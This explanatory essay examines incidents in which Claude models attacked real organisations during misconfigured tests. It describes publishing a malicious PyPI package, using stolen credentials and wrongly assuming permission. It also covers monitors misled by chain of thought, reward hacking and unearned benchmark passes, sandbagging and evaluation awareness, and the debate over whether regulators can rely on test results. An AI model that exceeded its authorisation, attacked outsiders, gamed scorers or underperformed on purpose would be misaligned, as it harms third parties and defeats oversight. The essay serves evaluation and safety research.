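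According to its prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test environment was connected to the internet because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environment. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in the model's own conduct. On this view, Claude attacked real systems because it believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were simulated.

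The review missed an incident because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. As in the OpenAI investigation, part of the difficulty was deciding which transcripts to read.

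In September Anthropic withdrew its diagnosis, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. It still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environment had been sealed off. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems, but not why it kept attacking them despite good evidence that they were real. To investigate that, Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the original transcripts, changed the evidence they saw, and measured how often they continued attacking.

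In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout the incident, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation in its chain of thought.

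Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, whereas the model in the original run had clearly said so of only 1%. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because the copies didn't see the earlier context, including the assurance that there was no internet access. The experiments with changed evidence are more convincing. Anthropic added signs that the system was real at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of re-runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued in about 45% of re-runs with or without these signs. If the model had attacked mainly because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

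Mythos 5 abandoned its route to PyPI only when the evidence was explicit that the server was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of re-runs. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of re-runs if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity gave it a kind of momentum, which also affected how it interpreted new evidence.

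Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had a different fault. It recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the company's name was almost the same as the fictional target's. Anthropic therefore varied the evidence about whether the attack was permitted, as well as whether it was real.

| What Anthropic added before re-running Opus 4.7 | Re-runs in which it accessed or attacked the company's systems |
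|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real and had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The important cause of Opus 4.7's failure was its assumption that it had permission. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time, but when Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, it always admitted that nobody had.

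Re-runs of the third incident undermined Anthropic's cautious suggestion in July that more advanced models might respond better. In that incident, an internal research model, the newest of the three models, stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck. But when Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end a task it could no longer complete, without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline.

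The model in the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, tried to give up when it made its own target unreachable, but a fault in Anthropic's software blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a real organisation's system. Anthropic has studied this case less thoroughly than the others, but the faulty command is a clear contextual factor.

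A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also suggests that a misconfigured environment was not the whole problem. In August the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

Anthropic's experiments have weaknesses too. The edited transcripts do not perfectly reproduce the original environment, and a model restarted halfway through an attack may simply continue what it finds in the transcript. AI models also graded most of the results, so Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

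The company had the same problem with AI readers as the investigators at OpenAI. It tested one of its monitoring systems, an AI model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous actions, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, apparently because Mythos 5's chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. When the company removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50%. An AI reader may therefore judge an agent's conduct better if it first looks at the actions alone.

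### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It found mild forms, such as deciding that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules, in about 2 to 3% of training episodes. The habit did not become more common as training went on, which it should have done if training had been rewarding it.

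In a much smaller share of episodes, 0.025%, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, as they in fact were during training. Anthropic suggests that a model trained largely in simulations may come to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. This would fit what Mythos 5 did, but it remains a hypothesis.

The best evidence comes from an experiment on training. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more exercises in respecting limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, and now calls that a mistake. The experiment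 shows that such exercises reduce biased reasoning, but not where the biased reasoning came from, and Anthropic says it found no definitive root cause.

In another experiment, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, with an impossible task and a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of the eight released Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be more willing to engage in reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. Reward hacking means earning a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's agents may have acquired a similar tendency in training, but the experiment tested another company's model in a simplified setting, and only OpenAI has the training records that could confirm whether they did.

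### What a full investigation should answer

In July 2026, before the visits to OpenAI, METR published an account of what an independent investigation of agents' behaviour after an incident could cover. According to Wijk and colleagues, it contained close counterparts to their first six questions and the three matters outside their scope.

| Question | OpenAI's agents (Wijk and colleagues) | Claude models (Anthropic) |
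|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol | Four Claude models, one of them internal |
| What instructions did they have? | To use only one specified vulnerability | To find the flag, with no internet access and no stated limits on where to look |
| What did they do? | Reconstructed, with small gaps | Reconstructed for three incidents, summarised for the fourth |
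| How did they reason? | Taken from chains of thought | Taken from chains of thought, then tested by experiment for three models |
| Did they hide their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people | No attempt found |
| Did they work together? | Yes, about 1,200 agents | No |
| Was it part of a wider pattern? | Out of scope | No other case as serious in 481 million transcripts, but similar behaviour in simulations |
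| Would they have done worse? | Out of scope | Partly studied, in simulations |
| How did it arise in training? | Out of scope | Studied, without finding a root cause |

Anthropic's review covers more of METR's list, though its answer on whether the models would have done worse is weak. In 150 runs of a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, 82% of the time. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of their runs. The AI model running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably inflated these figures. Whenever a model did severe harm, its chain of thought correctly described the setting as at least partly fake, so the results don't show what the models would do if they were certain that real people would suffer.

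The broader coverage comes from access that only a developer has to its own models, training runs and hundreds of millions of transcripts. But Anthropic was also investigating itself. Its diagnosis changed substantially between July and September, and outsiders learned of the change because the company chose to publish it. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its reading. It also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks to independently investigate all four incidents.

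## Why must a success be explained too?

OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their models because the models had attacked real organisations. People rarely ask what caused a pass, because nothing seems to have gone wrong. But a pass is evidence of an ability only if the system passed in the way the test's designers assumed. If an agent is supposed to repair software itself but copies the repair from the internet, the pass shows that it can search, not that it can program. Safety tests have the same weakness. If a model refuses to sabotage a project only because it has recognised that the project is a test, its refusal is poor evidence of how it would treat a real one.

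*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) calls a pass "unearned" if the system did not solve the task in the intended sense. It calls the pass a violation only if the transcript shows a specific way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a link to the grade. In one case, an agent had to write seven tests for a program. It wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the marking scheme required an existing one, and it passed anyway. That pass was unearned, but the agent had not cheated. The fault lay in the scoring or the instructions, so retraining the model would not have fixed it.

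### Shortcuts in the data

A system can pass a test by relying on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

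In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found the same thing in an image classifier that was good at recognising horses, trained on a public collection of photographs called PASCAL VOC 2007. The researchers used a method that marks which parts of a picture contributed most to the classifier's answer. For some horse pictures, the important part was a line of text naming the photograph's source, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. When the researchers removed the text, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the text onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse. The test score could not reveal the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection and carried the same text.

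Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported AI systems that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) showed that such systems looked accurate but failed on X-rays from new hospitals. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients had often come from different sources, so any feature that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists these distinguishing features as markers for the left and right sides of the body, other annotations, and image borders.

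DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing a system at a hospital that supplied none of the training data is not enough to rule out a shortcut, because the shortcut may work there too. Suppose that two hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A system that had learned to recognise portable X-rays would do well at both, but would fail at a third hospital that uses the portable machine for everyone. Good results at a new site therefore rule out only the shortcuts that don't work there. To rule out the others, someone has to find out which features the system relies on.

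### Answers the system has already seen

Many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) are public, so a model's training data may include the questions and their answers. The model can then reproduce an answer without being able to work it out. Evaluators call such a test contaminated. They can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores, but a lower score on the new questions is evidence of contamination only if they are no harder than the old ones.

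Answers can also reach a system during the test. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares agents on many benchmarks, tested an agent that came with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent's prompt contained several worked examples, some of which were tasks from the benchmark. The researchers discovered this only when they analysed the agent's logs after the evaluation, and they then dropped the agent from their results.

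Agents with internet access can find test answers online. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found agents searching the web for walkthroughs and flags for security exercises. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes a study in which a model's performance fell by about 15% when researchers blocked a site that hosted many benchmarks.

According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, when it inferred that its question might come from a benchmark. It checked a list of known benchmarks until it identified the right one. The answers were encrypted, but the method and the password were in public code, so the model wrote a program to decrypt them and obtained all 1,266 answers.

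### Reward hacking and faulty scorers

Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI looked for unearned passes in 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. AI models judged each run, and a second AI judge challenged every verdict. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed with each other on whether the pass was earned in 34 of them. The judgement therefore isn't always easy, even for people who defined the terms.

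The most common violations involved the git history, which is the record of a software project's past changes. On SWE-Bench Pro, an agent receives a copy of a real project and has to make a particular change, such as fixing a bug. In some copies, the git history still contained the change that the project's own programmers later made, so an agent could look it up and copy it.

Luo and colleagues compared models on tasks that all the models in a comparison had passed, and measured the share of tasks on which at least one passing run was a violation. For Anthropic's models, the share rose from 24% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% with Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% with Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's, it rose from 2% with GPT-5.1 to 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero with GPT-6 Astra.

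The recent fall does not necessarily mean that developers have solved the problem. Part of it comes from how tasks are counted, because a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it instead, and the task then drops out of the comparison. This effect is small for Fable 5.1. On the 36 tasks that it and Fable 5 both passed, Fable 5's share was still 67%. But the newest models may have had fewer opportunities to exploit tasks, because the researchers did not keep access to git histories and the internet the same for every model. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment.

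Rates from other tests are very different. On SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark of the same type, CAISI found that agents had succeeded by looking at newer code in at least 0.1% of its logs, and by disabling checks in at least 0.2%. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks, and seven agents engaged in reward hacking in 57.1% of runs on average. That figure measures how readily agents take a planted shortcut, not how often ordinary benchmarks contain one. Because the rate depends so much on the model, the task and the setup, evaluators have to measure it themselves rather than rely on a figure from another study.

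A scorer can also give undeserved marks when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports a fault that gave an empty submission full marks. In a case from Luo and colleagues, an agent had to find information in an online article about works of art, but the page it fetched contained only the introduction. The agent still wrote "The article states it directly", added a gallery number that appeared nowhere in the text, and passed. The transcript does not show that the agent was trying to exploit the scorer, but a user who relied on such an agent for research would eventually receive an invented fact.

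### How much can invalid passes change a score?

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on METR's longest tasks. The true rate may be higher, since METR could count only the cheating it detected. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to an estimation task and then widened its stated margin of error so that its result would not look suspiciously precise.

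To see what such a rate does to a score, suppose that an agent attempts 100 tasks and passes 50, and that 16% of the passes turn out to be invalid. That makes 8 invalid passes and 42 real successes, so the score falls from 50% to 42%. (METR's own figure applies only to its longest tasks, so it would probably overstate the correction for a benchmark with many short ones.)

Suppose that 25 of the 100 tasks are much harder than the others, and that the agent passed 10 of the hard tasks and 40 of the other 75. The correction to its score on the hard tasks depends on how many of the 8 invalid passes were on those tasks.

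| Tasks | Apparent passes | Real successes if the invalid passes are spread evenly | Real successes if all 8 are among the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 easier tasks | 40 (53%) | 33.6 (45%) | 40 (53%) |
| 25 hardest tasks | 10 (40%) | 8.4 (34%) | 2 (8%) |
| All 100 tasks | 50 (50%) | 42 (42%) | 42 (42%) |

The overall score is the same in both cases, but the score on the hardest tasks falls by about 6 percentage points in one and by 32 in the other. Someone who wants to know whether a new model can do things that older models couldn't will look mainly at the hardest tasks, and would get the wrong answer from the uncorrected score.

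Invalid passes probably cluster on harder tasks, because an agent that can solve a task honestly has less to gain from cheating. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted reward hacking in about 80% of attempts at one programming task when METR made it hard enough. AI companies report much lower overall rates for their models, and 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to the difficulty of METR's tasks.

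The effect was so strong in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June that it could not settle on a score. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) calculated it in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
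| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given, as METR's tasks are not reliable in this range |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

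None of the three treatments is quite right, because cheating on a task does not prove that the agent would have failed it otherwise. The best way to check is to remove the shortcut and run the task again. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding 11 BrowseComp questions that the model had answered by unintended means. With the leaked answers blocked, it still got 8 of the 11 right, and its overall BrowseComp score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. In a case from Luo and colleagues, three models were supposed to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot but passed by downloading an existing one. When the researchers blocked internet access and gave each model three new attempts, only one of the nine succeeded. Although both sets of passes looked equally suspect in the transcripts, the BrowseComp passes mostly reflected a real ability and the robot passes mostly didn't.

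A repair can also fail without anyone noticing. On one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked access to the git history and confirmed that the original trick no longer worked. But in one of seven new attempts, an agent found another copy of the protected material elsewhere in the files. Evaluators therefore need to read transcripts from the repaired test as well.

### When a model recognises the test

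In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a system detecting that it is being evaluated. On BrowseComp, evaluation awareness helped the same model find the answers. In a safety test, it can make a model behave better than it otherwise would, in which case a pass is no evidence of how the model behaves when it does not detect a test. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misconduct was very low, but recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

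Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, checked GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The news site Forkast reports that the model tried to work out what the test was for and to adjust its behaviour accordingly. In about 70% of the samples where it did this, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring. These wrong guesses don't make the test's results reliable. A model that behaves well because it has misidentified the test is still responding to the test, and might act differently in ordinary use.

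Apollo also found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them just as often without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Forkast assumes the second, but a count of the model's statements can't show which explanation is right.

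A drop in visible misconduct may mean that a model behaves better or that it hides its misconduct better. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection. By this reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's clean record on SWE-Bench Pro is good news only if the judges would have caught a violation. They probably would have caught the usual one, reading the git history, because an agent has to issue a command to do that, whatever it writes in its chain of thought.

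Measuring whether a model can tell tests from real use helps evaluators interpret a good result on a safety test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute has a model act as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, where it has opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers also examine how well the model distinguishes evaluations from deployment. If it cannot tell them apart, its good conduct in the simulation is much better evidence of how it would behave in a real company.

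### When a failure hides an ability

Tests can also make a capable system look incapable. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the airline portion of TAU-bench, in which an agent handles a simulated customer's requests under a written company policy. The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. AI judges then read the logs for signs that an agent marked as failing had in fact acted correctly, and the researchers checked each task themselves.

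They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer broke the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a booking that the policy did not allow anyone to cancel. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The researchers measured how often 13 agents would succeed at a task five times out of five. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which means the agents almost never did so on the faulty tasks.

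Removing tasks that nearly everyone fails will raise a score whether or not the tasks are faulty, so the correction depends on the check by hand. A team at Amazon had also reviewed the benchmark and reached the same verdict as Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5, one of the AI judges, flagged 35 tasks, but the researchers agreed with it on only 23. The AI judges were also instructed to ignore runs that the benchmark had marked as successes, so the 40.0% may include some unearned passes.

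Kirgis and colleagues collected other examples of scores that were too low:

- A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- CORE-Bench accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.
- Researchers at Transluce improved performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing software that the agent's environment lacked.
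- The UK AI Security Institute found that models had refused to attempt some cybersecurity tasks, and that the scorer had counted the refusals as failures.

Impossible tasks also lower scores. ExploitGym included some, and they prompted OpenAI's agents to look for ways to cheat. A model may also fail on purpose. In a test by Apollo, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and concluded, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly".

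Underestimates are particularly dangerous in tests for harmful abilities, where a low score is reassuring. A model that refuses to attack a computer system in a test may still be able to do it for a user who gets around the refusal. If an evaluator records the refusal as inability, the developer may release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

### What to report beside a score

Readers cannot distinguish these cases if they see only a percentage. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the share of unearned passes alongside the score. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are even more informative because they show how much the result depends on the treatment of cheating. When the choice of treatment matters that much, an evaluator should report the score under each one, and separately for the hardest tasks.

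Readers also need to know how the evaluator looked for invalid results. "No cheating found" means little if nobody read the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute manually reviews transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Every model it examined for cheating had attempted it, and when asked afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, so a model's own account can't replace the review. If AI judges read the transcripts, the report should state how often they agreed with people, preferably on runs that weren't used to write the judges' instructions, as Kirgis and colleagues advise.

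The review should cover failures as well as passes, and the report should list faulty tasks, refusals, and runs that ended because the agent ran out of time or money. The report should also describe the prompt, the tools, the agent's internet access and its budget, since a change in any of these can change the score. For a safety test, the report should also state how often the model mentioned being tested and whether it could tell the test from real use.

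Evaluators should check that the logs are accurate. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined 2,334 public records of agents taking the TAU-bench airline test. In 68% of them, the software had recorded the grader's actions as if the agent had taken them. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed it taking the complete correct sequence of actions.

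Others should be able to check the evidence. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, lists every deliberate attempt at reward hacking found in the audited leaderboard runs, along with the score each attempt received. AI models read every run, and people checked each finding. The creators counted an attempt only if the agent's commands showed its purpose, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they reveal. The creators also published eleven borderline cases they did not count, so readers who disagree can recalculate the total.

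## Could regulators rely on test results alone?

Suppose evaluators have read the transcripts, repaired the faulty tasks and removed the invalid passes, so that a system's test results are sound. A regulator could approve the system on those results without asking why it works. The argument for doing so is serious and draws largely on medicine.

### The case for performance

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, but its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients would have gained nothing if regulators had withheld these drugs until someone could explain how they worked.

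Treatments with convincing explanations, on the other hand, have often failed. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were developing more cancer, and dying at a higher rate, than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although someone had reason to expect each to work.

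Requiring explanations may also lead to deaths. If nobody can explain the most accurate system for detecting a disease, a regulator who insists on one that can be explained will leave some patients undiagnosed. Critics have called this preference a potential "lethal prejudice", a charge that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) report but reject in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that the benefits of explaining medical AI are not what they appear. The explanations they discuss come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first model's outputs. The second model can't imitate the first perfectly without being the same model, so its explanation may not match what produced the diagnosis. They say a doctor who reads it gains "ersatz understanding" and may become overconfident. They want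 regulators to ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to require clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices.

This would make regulation stricter in one respect. When Babic and colleagues wrote, most medical AI in the United States had reached the market because its maker had shown it was equivalent to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. They also note that many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. Doctors trust a drug because experts at the regulator have examined it, and they could trust an AI device for the same reason.

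The argument is strong against untested explanations, but it does not count against finding causes by experiment. Babic and colleagues accept that imitation models can suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. They would also like users to be able to vary the inputs and see how the output changes, as Karvonen and colleagues did with Gemma.

### Should machines meet a standard that people do not?

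Human experts can't fully explain their decisions either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) notes that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. It quotes a researcher who says a well-dressed young applicant is more likely than an unshaven one to get a loan from a human credit checker. The checker would presumably give a different reason for the decision.

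In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could explain its decisions fully and satisfactorily. Zerilli and colleagues object that this is a double standard, which could keep AI out of the fields where it has most to offer. They support a right to an explanation, but think it should resemble the reasons people give, such as the main factors behind a decision, rather than describe a system's "innards". For example, if Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, a description of her neurons would not be a better explanation.

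According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people apply the double standard, demanding more from algorithms than from people, because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that humans are opaque but argues that their opacity is less dangerous than that of AI systems. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so people make familiar kinds of mistakes. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may fail in ways that no person would. Hill adds that if new kinds of people appeared who were as varied and changeable as AI systems, we shouldn't entrust decisions to them either.

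The model that outscored radiologists without seeing any X-rays supports Hill. An examiner can assume that a human candidate has looked at the picture, but not that an AI system has. Evaluators can also run an AI system a thousand times with one fact changed, which no court could do with a judge. The lack of such evidence about people is a poor reason to ignore it for AI systems.

### How much can a clean record prove?

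Suppose that a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − *p*, and if the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a system has passed every test, statisticians ask how high *p* could be before such a clean record became implausible. They usually draw the line where the record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

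(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, the system might still fail as often as once in 100 uses. After 3,000, it might still fail as often as once in 1,000.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Driving that far without a death would show only that the cars were probably no deadlier than human drivers. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 435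 million miles.

Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so measuring their rates takes far less driving. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's figures for 95% confidence. The figures in the second row also give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
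| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for a fleet of 100 cars. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, objects that a fleet of 100 is arbitrarily small, and calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would take 14 years. Jones has a fair point about the arithmetic, but driving that many cars is no longer a test before release, because other road users bear the risk while the evidence builds up.

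Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has come close to the 275 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports 271 million driverless miles, over which the company says it had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If nobody had died in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate in 2013.

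The evidence on ordinary crashes is much better. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This result is useful to a regulator, and obtaining it didn't require explaining the cars' decisions.

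But an average can hide local problems. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin was an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. A regulator who wants to know whether the next city will resemble Austin has to find out why Austin's results differed.

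Software is cheaper to test than cars. A developer could put three million questions to a chatbot, and if every answer were safe, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers would be one in a million. But if people asked it 100 million questions a day, as many as 100 of the answers might still be dangerous.

### When the calculation breaks down

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use, and if the system behaves in use as it did when tested. Aspirin meets these conditions fairly well, because the tablet in the pharmacy is chemically the same as the one in the trial, and a tablet can't recognise that it is being tested. AI systems often don't meet these conditions. Knowing the cause of a system's behaviour helps with some of the resulting problems but not others.

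Suppose a test's 300 questions are really three questions, each reworded 100 times, and the system always treats the rewordings alike. If it passes them all, it has passed three tests, not 300, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 63%, not 1%. If evaluators know which features of a question affect the system, they can write questions that differ in those features. But this knowledge doesn't give them a failure rate, because they may know exactly what triggers a mistake without knowing how often users will supply the trigger.

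Even deaths on the road are not quite independent, because several people can die in one crash. The website Driverless Future therefore criticises Kalra and Paddock for counting deaths rather than fatal crashes. By its figures, counting crashes would raise the required distance by about 9%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Differences between tests and real use are a bigger problem. Rich Caruana and colleagues worked on models that predict which pneumonia patients are likely to die. A neural network was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma at lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their risk. If a hospital had used the network to decide who could do without intensive care, it would have denied asthma patients the treatment that made the prediction true.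 Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

People who favor relying on test results can correctly reply that the network's prediction was right, that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested, and that a trial of that decision would have exposed the problem. But the trial might have exposed it by harming patients with asthma, whereas people who understood the model could see the danger in advance. An explanation can therefore be valuable before a trial, because researchers can use it to decide what to look for and whether the trial is safe to run.

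Explanations are less helpful for conditions that nobody has thought of. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) mentions a system that diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patients' characteristics and hospital procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray. Finding that shortcut would not rule out others.

Test results also don't reliably predict how a system will behave when people attack it. A person who wants a chatbot's help with a crime will keep rewording the request until something works. Regulators can learn little about how long that will take from the average failure rate on typical questions.

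A model may also behave differently in real use than it did in testing. If it recognises the tests, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the difference. Updates create a more routine problem, because each new version of a system has, strictly speaking, passed no tests. Engineers can sometimes show that a change to an ordinary program affects only one part of it, but retraining a language model can affect any of its behaviour.

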